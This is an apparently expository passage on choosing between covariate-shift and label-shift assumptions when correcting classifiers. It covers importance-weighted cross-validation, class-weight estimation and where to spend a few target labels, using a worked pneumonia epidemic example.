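Importance-weighted cross-validation needs no target labels, but it relies on the assumption behind its weights. In the epidemic example, an analyst who assumes covariate shift would estimate a log loss of 0.49 bits for the old probabilities and 0.80 for the corrected ones. The actual losses are 1.04 and 0.70, so the analyst would choose the worse classifier. Cross-validation with class weights would give the right figures here, but misleading ones if the data had a covariate shift. Cross-validation can therefore help an analyst choose a penalty or a model under a given assumption, but not choose the assumption itself.

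Some choices under label shift need only source labels. Lipton and colleagues suggest estimating class weights with the classifier whose confusion matrix has the largest σ_min. If that value is below a preset threshold, their algorithm sets all the weights to 1. They also advise correcting a classifier only after a test has detected a shift, because an unnecessary correction adds noise. An analyst who can choose which examples to collect should aim for equal numbers from each class, which limits the size of the weights.

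The direction of causation is a reasonable starting point for choosing between covariate shift and label shift, and the feature check can then rule out label shift. Calculating the predictions under both assumptions is also useful, because the choice matters little if they lead to the same decisions.

If the decisions differ, a few target labels may help more than a better estimator. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues raise the possibility of an expert who can diagnose a limited number of patients in the target population, and ask which patients would be most useful to diagnose. In the epidemic example, these are patients with a cough, because the predictions under the two assumptions differ most for them. Among 20 randomly chosen patients with a cough, the expert should find about 15 with pneumonia under label shift and about 6 under covariate shift.
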